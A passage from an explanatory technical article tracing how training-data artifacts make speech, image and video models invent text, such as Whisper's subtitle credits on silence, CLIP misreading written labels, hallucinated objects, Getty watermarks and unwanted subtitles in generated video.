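Whisper's developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and kept only some of those without speech, which they used to train the model to output a special "no speech" marker. The paper doesn't explain how they identified these segments. The easiest way is to check whether the transcript is empty for those 30 seconds. If they did this, closing music with a credit in its transcript would count as speech, and all such segments would stay in the data, while some of the correctly blank ones would be removed. Removing blank segments in this way made the credit the most common target for silence in the invented corpus described earlier.

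In the last step, Radford and colleagues trained an initial model, totaled its errors for each data source, and manually inspected the sources that were both large and error-prone. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were out of sync with it, as well as machine-made captions that the first filter had missed. This procedure works well for finding bad sources, but it can easily miss a few bad lines in an otherwise good one. In a 90-minute film with 9,000 spoken words, for example, a four-word credit would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the error rate. It would add nothing if the initial model had already learned to output the credit over closing music.

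This reconstruction is an inference. Whisper's outputs make it nearly certain that some credits survived, but they don't show at which step. They also suggest that the surviving credits were common, because Whisper was trained for only two or three passes over its data and probably would not have memorized a name that appeared at the end of a single film.

### Guessed speaker names

The developers traced one artifact, the guessed speaker names described earlier, to training transcripts that name the speaker. The guessed names disappeared after brief fine-tuning on transcripts without names. Transcripts with names are not wrong, and they are often better than those without, so a quality filter is unlikely to remove them. The model learned from them that a name comes before the speech, and it guessed a plausible one. The wording of a subtitle credit is also regular, so the model can reproduce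 the entire line.

### Recordings without speech

In 2025 a team led by Mateusz Barański ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech, so the correct output was no text. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of this invented text and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. The invented text also included a credit for the subtitlers of Amara.org, an online subtitling platform. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so these phrases were the model's most probable outputs.

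*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists applause markers and words that imitate animal sounds among Whisper's common hallucinations. Subtitles for deaf viewers describe such sounds, so a model that outputs "woof" for a barking dog may have learned this from good labels.

Zolkepli measured higher rates in 2026, on 1,810 clips without speech. The table shows how often the output contained words.

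| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with faint room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

All three models failed on every clip if a lone full stop counts as output. Zolkepli let the models choose the language, whereas Barański's team fixed it to English and left most other settings at their defaults, probably including Whisper's check for silence. The two studies also used different recordings. Neither therefore gives a general rate, but both are strong evidence that the behavior is common.

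Invented text can be almost absent from results on ordinary test data. Zolkepli searched several speech and sound collections for clips on which a model either repeated a token at least six times or produced words where a separate detector found no speech. In AudioSet, which contains noisy YouTube clips, 54.7% of clips met one of these conditions. The figure was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but contains only segments cut to speech, and 0.05% in recordings of parliamentary debates.

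### Credits in other languages

The stock phrases vary by language, and Zolkepli collected 40,891 of them in 100 languages. Chinese users report that large-v3 transcribes silence or background noise as a request to like, subscribe, share and donate to two named programs. The transcript of another Chinese recording ended with a credit for a volunteer subtitler. In English, one user got "Transcription by CastingWords", the name of a transcription company. The phrase can also vary within a language. Besides the ZDF credit, Healy quotes a user whose German output was "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much").

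One other case supports the earlier explanation that the model learns a link between a kind of audio and its text, while another supports the rival explanation that it falls back on common text.

A user noticed that Whisper sometimes inserted strings such as "FCSp4 3.20" into transcripts of classical music broadcasts, and eventually recognized them as codes from figure skating score sheets. Skaters often perform to classical music, and competition videos may well have carried these codes in their subtitles. A learned link between this kind of music and the text that accompanied it explains the codes better than a general fallback to common training text, since skating codes are unlikely to be common. However, this is only one user's observation.

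The second case comes from the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world. Its *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes running Whisper on a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. For almost 20 minutes, large-v1 output little except English requests to subscribe and hopes that viewers had enjoyed the video. Large-v3 did much the same for the last few minutes. A news broadcast presumably consists mostly of speech, so silence is unlikely to explain all of this. Whisper had less than 1,000 hours of training data for most languages, and it may get little more information from speech it can barely recognize than from noise. That fits the fallback explanation, which Zolkepli favors.

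The GDELT Project also concludes that OpenAI made no effort to clean its data. But Radford and colleagues describe filters that OpenAI used, although these evidently did not remove sign-offs of this kind.

### Invented sentences after real speech

Whisper also invents text when it transcribes recordings of people talking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's paid transcription service on interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. In the spring of 2023, the service invented phrases or sentences when transcribing 1.4% of the segments. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. When the researchers compared only speakers with similar backgrounds, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%.

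Of the invented passages, 38% were judged harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the passages, and false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. Another 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or referring readers to a website. When one speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to the transcript.

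But most of the invented text was not such boilerplate. After a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", one run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and another added one to dip sticks in egg wash. This looks more like a language model continuing a recipe. Bad training pairs could still have contributed. If a transcript runs ahead of its audio, the target text for a segment may end with words that aren't spoken in it, and thousands of such pairs could teach a model to continue after the speaker has stopped. Radford and colleagues found many misaligned transcripts, but no published experiment connects them to this behavior.

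*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes both types in a much smaller sample, in which 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. One transcript ended with a credit that began "Subtitles by". In another conversation, a woman talked about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much" in German. The researchers could not find a pattern in when this happened.

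Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses lead to invented text, and their data partly supports this. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more time without voice than the rest, at 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others. Using a statistical model that accounted for the number of words and the speaker's background, the researchers estimated that the odds of invented text would be about 2.6 times as high for a segment without any voice as for one without pauses. Segments with more words were also more likely to contain invented text. Pauses therefore seem to be a cause, but they don't explain most of the differences between segments.

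The study's method probably undercounts subtitle credits. To find candidates, Koenecke and colleagues ran the same audio through Whisper twice, a few weeks apart for most speakers, and looked for transcripts that differed between runs and contained more words than the speaker had said. As the researchers acknowledge, a segment would not count if Whisper invented the same text both times, so the overall rate of 1.4% is also likely to be too low.

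They explain the phrases typical of YouTube by citing press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Those reports are evidence about GPT-4's training data, not Whisper's. The phrases themselves are better evidence that Whisper learned from online video.

### How much decoding explains

When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, it warned that the model might transcribe words nobody had spoken and attributed this to noisy training data, according to The Decoder. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI describe the remaining errors in long recordings as a combination of problems with language models, with models that convert one sequence into another, and with aligning text and audio.

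Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows. It first looks for the most probable text, then tries again with more randomness if that text compresses too well, which is a sign of repetition, or if the average log probability of its tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token. Koenecke and colleagues were surprised that invented text changed between runs even though they had set the temperature to zero, and suggested that Whisper relies too much on language modeling. If the paid service uses the same procedure, a simpler explanation is that Whisper uses random draws to transcribe segments for which its first attempt has low probability.

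The procedure also includes a check for silence. Radford and colleagues found that the probability of the "no speech" marker was not reliable enough by itself, so Whisper treats a window as silent only if this probability is above 60% and the average log probability of the text is also below −1. A stock phrase can therefore get past the check if its average log probability is −1 or higher, even when the "no speech" probability is above 60%.

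Suppose a credit has eight tokens. The first has a probability of 30%, and the other seven have 95% each, because the rest of a familiar line is easy to predict once it has begun. The average log probability is then:

(ln 0.30 + 7 ln 0.95) / 8 ≈ −0.20

This is well above −1, so Whisper would keep the credit even if the "no speech" marker had a probability of 90%. The repetition test would also miss it, because a credit that appears once is not repetitive. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a check based on the model's confidence is weakest against text the model has memorized.

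Loops depend more on decoding. Radford and colleagues report that loops are more frequent when Whisper always picks the most probable token, so they used beam search with a beam size of 5. Across seven collections of long recordings, this reduced the average word error rate from 11.0% to 10.6%, though the rate rose on two collections. The tests did not count invented text separately, so they don't show whether a larger beam makes stock phrases more frequent, as it does with copied sentences in translation.

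Whisper can also use the text from one window as context for the next. This lowered the average error rate slightly but raised it from 4.6% to 6.2% on clips from a television show. It may also have contributed to the repetition in the transcript of the Ethiopian broadcast. Many of the repeated sentences begin exactly 30 seconds apart, so Whisper evidently produced the sign-off again in one window after another. We can't tell from the transcript whether the previous text or the audio caused this.

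Zolkepli's results roughly separate looping from invented text. Large-v3-turbo has 4 layers in the part that generates text, while large-v3 has 32, yet the two models produced words on silence and music about equally often. They differed greatly on clips in which a sound or word repeats a known number of times. In its worst 5% of clips, turbo output at least 18 times as many repetitions as there were, while large-v3's count was still about right at its 95th percentile. A smaller text generator thus seems to make looping much worse without making invented text over music more common. This would be expected if invented text came mainly from the training data, which was presumably similar for both models, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

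Barański's team found that the rate of invented text also varied with clip length, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* suggests that this is partly because Whisper generates text piece by piece. But Whisper also pads every input to 30 seconds with digital silence, so shorter clips get more silence. If training used the same padding, the last segment of nearly every video would have ended in silence, since few videos last an exact multiple of 30 seconds. Credits and "thanks for watching" also appear in the last segment, so Whisper could have learned to associate padding with sign-offs even when the videos themselves had no silent ending. This conjecture would explain why transcripts of short clips of ordinary speech, such as the sentence about Cinderella, sometimes end with thanks to the viewer.

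Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) measured how much each attention head in large-v3's text generator contributes to invented text. An attention head is a small component that selects which information to use. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) studies recognizers built around language models and attributes their invented text to relying on expectations about text at the expense of the audio. It also reports that larger speech models are more prone to the problem.

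Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, examined two recognizers unrelated to Whisper. Bypassing the last block of the part that processes audio changed the output on nearly every recording, while bypassing blocks in the middle had little effect. They conclude that the text can lose its connection to the audio at this last stage, but caution that this is a precondition for invented text, not a full explanation of it.

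These findings are compatible with the data explanation. They show where in a model the connection fails, but not why the model then outputs a credit for ZDF. The words come from the training data, which may also weaken the connection if many pairs contain text that the audio doesn't support.

### Later speech recognizers

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments on which Whisper had invented text through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable errors and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison excluded any recordings on which only the other services fail.

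Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) found in *HALAS* that the problem is more widespread. They tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of earnings calls, and people listened to 3,611 short clips to mark invented text. All seven models invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed. They also excluded clips without speech, so the problem is not limited to silence.

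On average, a model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its invented text. In Nvidia's Parakeet they made up 83%. Thirteen words and phrases appeared on all seven lists, including "thank you", "okay" and "question", but none of them is a subtitle credit. People often say such things on earnings calls, and some of the clips last less than a third of a second, so the models may have output what such short clips usually contain. If so, phrases can recur across models without errors in the training labels, and not every "thank you" from Whisper is evidence of bad subtitles.

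More recent models that can answer questions about audio still produce sign-offs. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which models were asked what the speaker said in a recording that contained only noise. Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!", and MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a sentence about a movie. Qwen2-Audio answered "Kids are talking by the door", which is one of the two sentences that actors read in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech, so that answer may come from a clean dataset that repeats a sentence many times. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly described the recording as white noise. The example covers a single recording, so it doesn't show how often these models fail in this way.

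Whisper's transcripts also serve as training data for other recognizers. Zolkepli lists Distil-Whisper, the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, and Granary, a dataset Nvidia used for newer versions of its models. The developers filtered the transcripts first. Zolkepli argues that filtering removes the invented text but leaves hardly any examples in which the right output is nothing, so the new model may still invent text. This is plausible, especially since translation models pass on some of their errors in a similar way, but Zolkepli did not test any of the models he names.

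OpenAI's service improved during 2023. In the spring, 312 of 374 transcripts of the 187 segments, or 83%, contained invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December, only 12 of the 187 segments produced any. The drop is too large to be random variation between runs. The researchers attribute it to updates in late November, but the study doesn't establish whether OpenAI changed the model or only the software around it.

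The open versions of Whisper have improved less. Large-v3 is still by far the most popular open recognizer in Zolkepli's comparison, with about 4.6 million downloads a month in 2026. It had the failure rates shown above. None of these studies tested the newest commercial systems. OpenAI added transcription of uploaded audio to ChatGPT in October 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) warn only that transcripts may contain errors.

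### Stray sounds in voice output

Models that generate speech can also add material that nobody asked for. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice mode on June 7, 2025, it listed a known problem that had persisted from earlier versions. In rare cases, the model produced "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who heard an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, although OpenAI did not serve ads at the time.

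OpenAI was investigating the problem but gave no cause. Training data is a likely one. Podcasts and online videos contain advertisements and have music under the speech, and training a model to reproduce such recordings would not penalize it for producing either. The advertisements in particular are hard to explain any other way. Gibberish could instead arise during generation, if small errors in the sound build on each other. Both explanations are inferences from the outputs, and OpenAI has confirmed neither.

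The company extended the same voice upgrade to free users in July 2025. In October 2026 it introduced a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, with more natural accents and additional voices. The announcement doesn't mention stray sounds, so it is unclear whether this model still produces them.

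## Unwanted text, watermarks and captions in image and video models

Pictures on the web often contain printed words, such as titles, prices, slogans and watermarks. When captions repeat these words, a model that matches images with text can learn to rely on the words instead of recognizing what a picture shows. A model that generates images or video can learn to add words nobody requested if its training captions leave out the words in the pictures.

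### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Suppose CLIP has to pick each image's own caption out of a training batch of 4,096, and 40 of the images show dogs. A model that recognizes dogs but can't tell them apart can at best give each of the 40 dog captions a probability of 1 in 40, for a loss of 3.7. Now suppose one of those images is a poster for a dog show, and its caption repeats the name of the show. A model that reads the name can find the right caption almost with certainty without recognizing the dog, so its loss on that image is close to zero.

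*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He et al., 2023) measured how often captions repeat text visible in their images in LAION-2B, a dataset of about 2 billion image-caption pairs. A text-recognition program found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all pairs, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. About 15% of caption words appeared in the image, or 30% when the researchers counted near-matches to allow for misreadings.

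Most of these captions are probably accurate, since the title of a book is a reasonable caption for its cover. They also tend to get high CLIP scores, and LAION's makers discarded all pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28. To test how much the score depends on printed words, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the images. The average score of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell only to 0.326 when they instead painted over areas of these images where other images had text. Images without text averaged 0.322, so printed words gave a pair an advantage in the selection.

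CLIP, which could read text in images, thus helped select data that teaches models to read. CC12M, a smaller collection filtered with rules instead of CLIP scores, has text in 37% of its images, and only 6% of its caption words appear in the image. This fits the idea that the CLIP filter raised the corresponding shares in LAION, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different samples of LAION-2B. They tested the models on ImageNet, where a model has to choose the right object name from 1,000 options, and on a set of 38 tasks that includes ImageNet. The table shows the results for one type of model trained on 12 million pairs.

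| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 21.8% |

Further samples of 3 million pairs suggest that captions repeating the text in an image reduce accuracy more than the text itself does. A model trained on images that all contained text, but whose captions repeated none of it, reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.4% for a random sample. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, and to 1.2% when all of them did, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Captions with more overlap also tend to be shorter, which may explain part of the decline.

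A high CLIP score can be a sign of bad training data. The researchers sorted image-caption pairs by how much their score fell when the text in the image was removed. The sample whose scores depended least on the text had an average score of 0.319, and a model trained on it reached 18.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The sample that depended most on the text had a higher average score, 0.376, but a model trained on it reached only 0.9%.

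Reading text in images is useful for some tasks, however. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that writes captions and answers questions about images. Training it only on images with text, rather than on a random sample, raised its accuracy on questions about printed words from 15.4% to 19.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs from 71.1% to 68.9%. Its score for captioning pictures that contain text rose from 53.7 to 92.1. A developer who wants a model to describe road signs would want some images with text in the training data.

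### Written labels that change the answer

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed OpenAI's CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that handwriting in a photograph can often change the model's answer. In the best-known example, CLIP labeled an apple as an iPod because somebody had attached a note reading "iPod" to it (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*).

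One would expect this from a model that learned from captions that repeat printed words. Such a picture on the web might well have a caption that mentions an iPod. But the test made CLIP choose one label from a list, and none of the labels described an apple with a note on it, so the example doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the apple. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that adding the written word to the candidate captions weakens the effect. At least some of the error therefore comes from the choice of labels.

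Later models still show this behavior. *SCAM* (2025) describes a test that uses photographs of objects next to misleading handwritten words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the 99 models in this test lost an average of 26% in accuracy. It also cites work that traces the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures.

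Models with the same design but different training data differ a lot in how often written words in an image mislead them, as would be expected if captions are the main cause. In the SCAM test, every version of one CLIP design recognized about 99% of the objects in images without the written words. With the words present, OpenAI's version recognized 40%, a version trained on LAION-2B recognized 63%, and the best version recognized 75%.

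These results also complicate the explanation. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a model trained on LAION-2B matched pictures of words to those words more strongly than OpenAI's model did, but in the SCAM test the LAION-2B model was misled less often. The two comparisons used models of different sizes and measured different abilities. A model can be good at reading text and still give more weight to the object when the text and the object conflict.

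Filtering by CLIP score doesn't have a consistent effect either. A model trained on CommonPool, a web collection, without filtering recognized 75% of the objects despite the written words. Selecting pairs by CLIP score lowered this to 58%, but LAION's filtering rules, which also use CLIP scores, left it at 75%. Captions that repeat printed words can explain why these models read text, but not fully how often they identify the text instead of the object.

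Qraitem and colleagues found that misspellings, word fragments and logos can also change a model's answer, even when they don't exactly name the wrong one. The same items often mislead models trained in different ways. Selecting the training data more carefully did not remove the problem, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of branding and advertising on the web, combined with captions that repeat visible words.

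An older example involves no captions. Chinese characters often appeared in ImageNet's pictures of cartons, and models trained on ImageNet tended to label other pictures that contained Chinese characters as cartons. The original labels were presumably correct, since the pictures did show cartons, so a regular association in correctly labeled data was enough to produce regular errors on other pictures.

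### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that write captions or chat about images sometimes mention things that the image doesn't show. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) found at least one absent object in about 10% of the sentences such models generated. The training dataset affected how the models behaved.

False captions can cause hallucinations, but so can true captions that are too detailed. For example, one caption in a dataset of carefully written descriptions mentions three limousines parked under a monorail track. A small model that works with low-resolution images may see only dark shapes. Training still rewards it for writing "three limousines", so it learns to supply a number and a type of car that it can't see. Training on accurate transcripts led Whisper to guess speaker names in much the same way.

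*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adapting captions to what each model could see. A language model first turned each caption into questions, such as how many limousines were under the track. The image model then answered each question several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, another language model edited that detail out of the caption, for instance by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". The study then compared an image model trained on the edited captions with one trained on the originals.

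With the edited captions, the share of statements that human judges found false fell from 33.4% to 17.1% for LLaVA-7B, a chat model that accepts images. It fell from 51.8% to 34.5% for TinyLLaVA, a smaller model, and only from 20.4% to 18.3% for a third model, PaliGemma. The judges saw 20 images per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. LLaVA-7B also became less informative. Its descriptions were about half as long and covered 31.8% of the facts in the human-written captions, down from 48.1%. Cutting sentences from the captions gave a worse balance between accuracy and detail, so shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement.

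In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the amount of false text in the training data. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the same chat model, on 100,000 examples after GPT-4o had replaced a chosen share of the correct answers and captions with false ones. For example, the false text gave the number of giraffes in a picture as two instead of three, or called the giraffes horses. The table shows average scores over 11 test sets.

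| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 false examples | 39.1 |
| The same, with 1.4% of the model's parameters disabled | 57.1 |

Leaving out 60,000 correct examples lowered the score by only 2.4 points, while replacing them with false ones lowered it by 22.6. A drop this large is unsurprising for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animals are horses, because the only false answer is the opposite of the true one. When 60% of these answers are false, the false answer is the most common target, and a well-fitted model should give it.

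The damage was limited to the types of task with false answers. When Gou and colleagues kept the examples for one type of task correct and put false ones elsewhere, the model's performance on that type stayed close to that of a model trained on correct data. The model had evidently learned to answer certain kinds of question wrongly without losing its ability to recognize things. The recovery after disabling a few parameters supports this, as does the finding that larger models trained on some false answers became better at judging whether a given answer was correct. However, these experiments changed only the last stage of training, and false captions throughout an image model's training might do damage that is harder to reverse.

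Models can also name absent objects even when every training caption is true and simple, because some objects usually appear together. Suppose 80% of the training captions that mention a keyboard also mention a mouse. A user then shows the model a dim picture of a desk with a keyboard, and what is visible is twice as likely if there is no mouse as if there is one. The odds of a mouse start at 4 to 1, and the visual evidence halves them to 2 to 1. The model therefore gives "mouse" a probability of 67%, and it mentions one if decoding picks the most probable output.

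Researchers can look for this effect with a test called POPE. According to *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025), the test asks about three groups of absent objects: random objects, objects common in the whole dataset, and objects that often occur with those in the picture. If a model outputs yes more often for the last group than for random objects, co-occurrence is a likely reason.

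The association can also come from text alone. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024), a captioning model described some envelopes as likely "for mailing purposes", which the paper attributes to the many texts that mention envelopes and mailing together. The paper also finds that most errors in machine-written captions concern color, position, quantity or specific features. Object co-occurrence can predict which absent object a model will name, but it does little to explain why a model counts two giraffes instead of three. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) treats co-occurrence as one of several factors.

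The experiment by Yanuka and colleagues also shows that co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. The original and edited captions described the same pictures, so the same objects appeared together, but the models trained on them produced different numbers of false statements. This doesn't completely separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of false captions, because the edited captions mention fewer objects and so contain fewer associations between words. Still, a model mentioning an object that isn't in the picture is weak evidence that its training data contained false captions.

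### Watermarks in generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images using their captions. The training loss covers the whole image, so the model has to reproduce a watermark as well as the subject. Suppose 30% of the training pictures of football matches have an agency's watermark, but the captions mention only the players and the match and don't indicate which pictures have it. A model that fits this data well will put a watermark on about 30% of the football pictures it generates.

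If captions mentioned the watermark, the model could learn to link it to those words and leave it out otherwise. When they don't, the model learns to associate the watermark with "photo" or "football match", just as it does the grass on the pitch. Captions rarely mention the grass either, so the training data doesn't indicate that users want the grass but not the watermark.

The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI that was trained on LAION-2B. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* recounts that Getty Images, a stock photo agency, shows its pictures online with visible Getty Images or iStock watermarks. Getty sued Stability AI in London, partly because Stable Diffusion had generated images with these watermarks. The High Court ruled on November 4, 2025.

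The judge, Joanna Smith, found that early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trademarks in what CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls "specific and quite limited instances". According to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025), some generated images had watermarks identical to iStock's, but the judge found only one infringing copy of the Getty Images watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that such a claim requires evidence about a particular model version and about realistic use.

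Most of Getty's other claims failed or never reached a decision. During the trial, the company dropped its claim about copying in training. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that the judge rejected the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, on the grounds that it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty got permission to appeal on this point.

The judge found that some versions of Stable Diffusion produced recognizable watermarks. The training data clearly included Getty's images, so the cause is about as certain as it can be without a controlled experiment. The case doesn't establish how often ordinary users would have seen a watermark. The judge's legal conclusion about storage doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the model can reproduce certain training images closely. The model can produce a watermark without copying a training image that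 closely, because the same mark appears on many different pictures and the model can add it to a new one.

### Subtitles in generated video

Google's video generator Veo 3, released in May 2025, produces sound together with the picture. *Flow 6/09/25 Update* (2025) warned users of Google's video tool that "speech can trigger subtitles" and said the company was working on the problem. These subtitles are part of the picture, so users can't switch them off. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Veo 3 often added nonsensical subtitles to clips with dialogue, even when the prompt asked for none.

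The likely explanation, which Google has not confirmed, is that many online videos of people talking have burned-in subtitles that the training captions often didn't mention. Google's technical report *Veo* states that Gemini models wrote captions for the training videos at several levels of detail. It describes filters for safety, compliance and quality but none for text on the screen. Google also removed videos with similar content to keep the model from copying particular elements of its training data, but this probably did little against subtitles, which recur in otherwise different videos. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (May 23, 2025) doesn't list subtitles among the known limitations.

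According to the technical report, Veo 3 is still poor at generating text, which would explain why the subtitles are nonsense. Subtitles nearly always have the same position, size and style, but their words differ from clip to clip, so a model can learn what subtitles look like long before it learns to spell.

The best measurements come from a student project at Stanford on LTX-2.3, an open video model with 22 billion parameters that also generates speech. The project used 960 prompts in which a person speaks Chinese, English, Japanese or Korean. Half of the prompts included "no subtitles" and the other half didn't mention subtitles. The model generated five clips for each prompt, and a program searched eight frames of every clip for text.

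The program found text in 81% of the frames, ranging from 76% for Korean to 87% for English. In 64% of the clips, every frame it checked had text, while only 5% had none. The text was garbled and unrelated to the spoken words. The rate was still 79% when the prompt included "no subtitles". It was highest for news and for people talking to the camera, at 87%, and lowest for voice-overs, at 73%. This is consistent with a link between the unwanted text and formats that often have subtitles, although the difference isn't large.

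The program used to produce these figures checked for dense edges in the lower part of the frame instead of recognizing letters, so it may have counted some patterned clothing or furniture as text. All the prompts asked for speech, so there is no rate for silent scenes to compare against. The conclusion that speech triggers the subtitles therefore depends on what the student saw while using the model, and the link to the training data is inferred from the model's outputs.

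The project also tried to correct the model. For each prompt, it paired the clip that had the least text with the one that had the most, then trained a small add-on to steer the model toward clips like the first. Since both clips came from the same prompt, subtitles were supposed to be the main difference between them. But for 72% of the prompts, none of the five clips was clean enough to use as the good example, which left only 267 usable pairs.

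This training reduced the subtitle rate from 81% to 68%. A larger add-on brought it to 62%, and an extra term that penalizes damage to the good clips brought it to 61%. Even the best version had text in most frames. The result is provisional, because the project's conclusion lists a complete evaluation of the corrected model as future work.

### Why asking for no subtitles may fail

Captions usually describe what is in a video and seldom what is missing, so if a training caption contains the word "subtitles", the video probably has them. The training data therefore contains many examples that link the word to on-screen text and few that could teach a model what "no subtitles" means. Adding "no subtitles" to a prompt could even make subtitles more likely, although it made them slightly less frequent in the LTX-2.3 measurements.

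Many image and video generators also accept a separate negative prompt, which lists things to avoid. It works through a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the user's prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅. It then combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s(ε(y) − ε(∅))

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. When s is above 1, the result moves further away from the estimate for the empty prompt. If a negative prompt such as "subtitles" replaces the empty prompt, the result moves away from the estimate for "subtitles" instead.

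When s = 1, the two ε(∅) terms cancel and only ε(y) remains, so the negative prompt has no effect. Developers often speed up a generator by training a second model to produce similar results in a few steps, and these faster models usually run at s = 1. According to the Stanford project, the fast versions of LTX-2.3 that people use in practice also run at s = 1.

Guidance can also make an unwanted overlay more frequent. In an idealized version, it multiplies the ordinary probability of an output by a factor that depends on how much more likely the prompt makes it:

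p(x) × (p(x|y) / p(x))ˢ

Suppose 10% of all training videos have subtitles, but 40% of those with speech do. For a prompt that asks for speech, with guidance scale s, outputs with subtitles have a weight of 0.1 × 4ˢ and those without have a weight of 0.9 × (2/3)ˢ. With s = 1, 40% of the generated clips would have subtitles, the same share as in the training videos with speech. With s = 2, the share rises to 80%, and with s = 3 to 96%. Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but it shows how subtitles could appear in most generated clips even if most training videos with speech had none, much as beam search increases the share of copied sentences in translation.

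### When slightly wrong captions help

Some errors in captions can improve an image generator. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 diffusion models on data with added errors. In ImageNet, they replaced the labels of some images with random ones. In CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, they swapped captions between randomly chosen pairs. The share of affected pairs ranged from 0 to 20%.

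Models trained with up to about 7.5% of these errors generated better and more varied images than models trained on the original data. On CC3M, the images also matched their prompts better, as measured by CLIP. With more errors, nearly all the measures worsened again, though some remained better than for models trained on the original data. The benefit remained after the models were adapted to follow outlines or maps of where objects should go. It also appeared with other kinds of error, such as captions altered by GPT-4.

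Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the limited size of the training set. A model trained on perfectly matched labels can come too close to reproducing the training images for each label. A few wrong labels weaken the link between a label and its particular training images, so the outputs cover more of the range of real images.

They proved a version of this for a simplified model in which each class of images forms a round cloud of points with d dimensions. Instead of swapping labels, they added random noise of strength γ to the numbers that represent the label. For a class with n training examples, the noise brings the generated images closer to the true distribution by an amount that is at least of order:

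γ²d / n

The proof requires γ to be at most of order 1/√n, where n is the size of the largest class. If all classes are equally large, the guaranteed improvement is therefore at most of order d/n², and doubling the number of examples per class cuts that limit to a quarter. This suggests the benefit could be much smaller for models trained on billions of images, but the researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger datasets.

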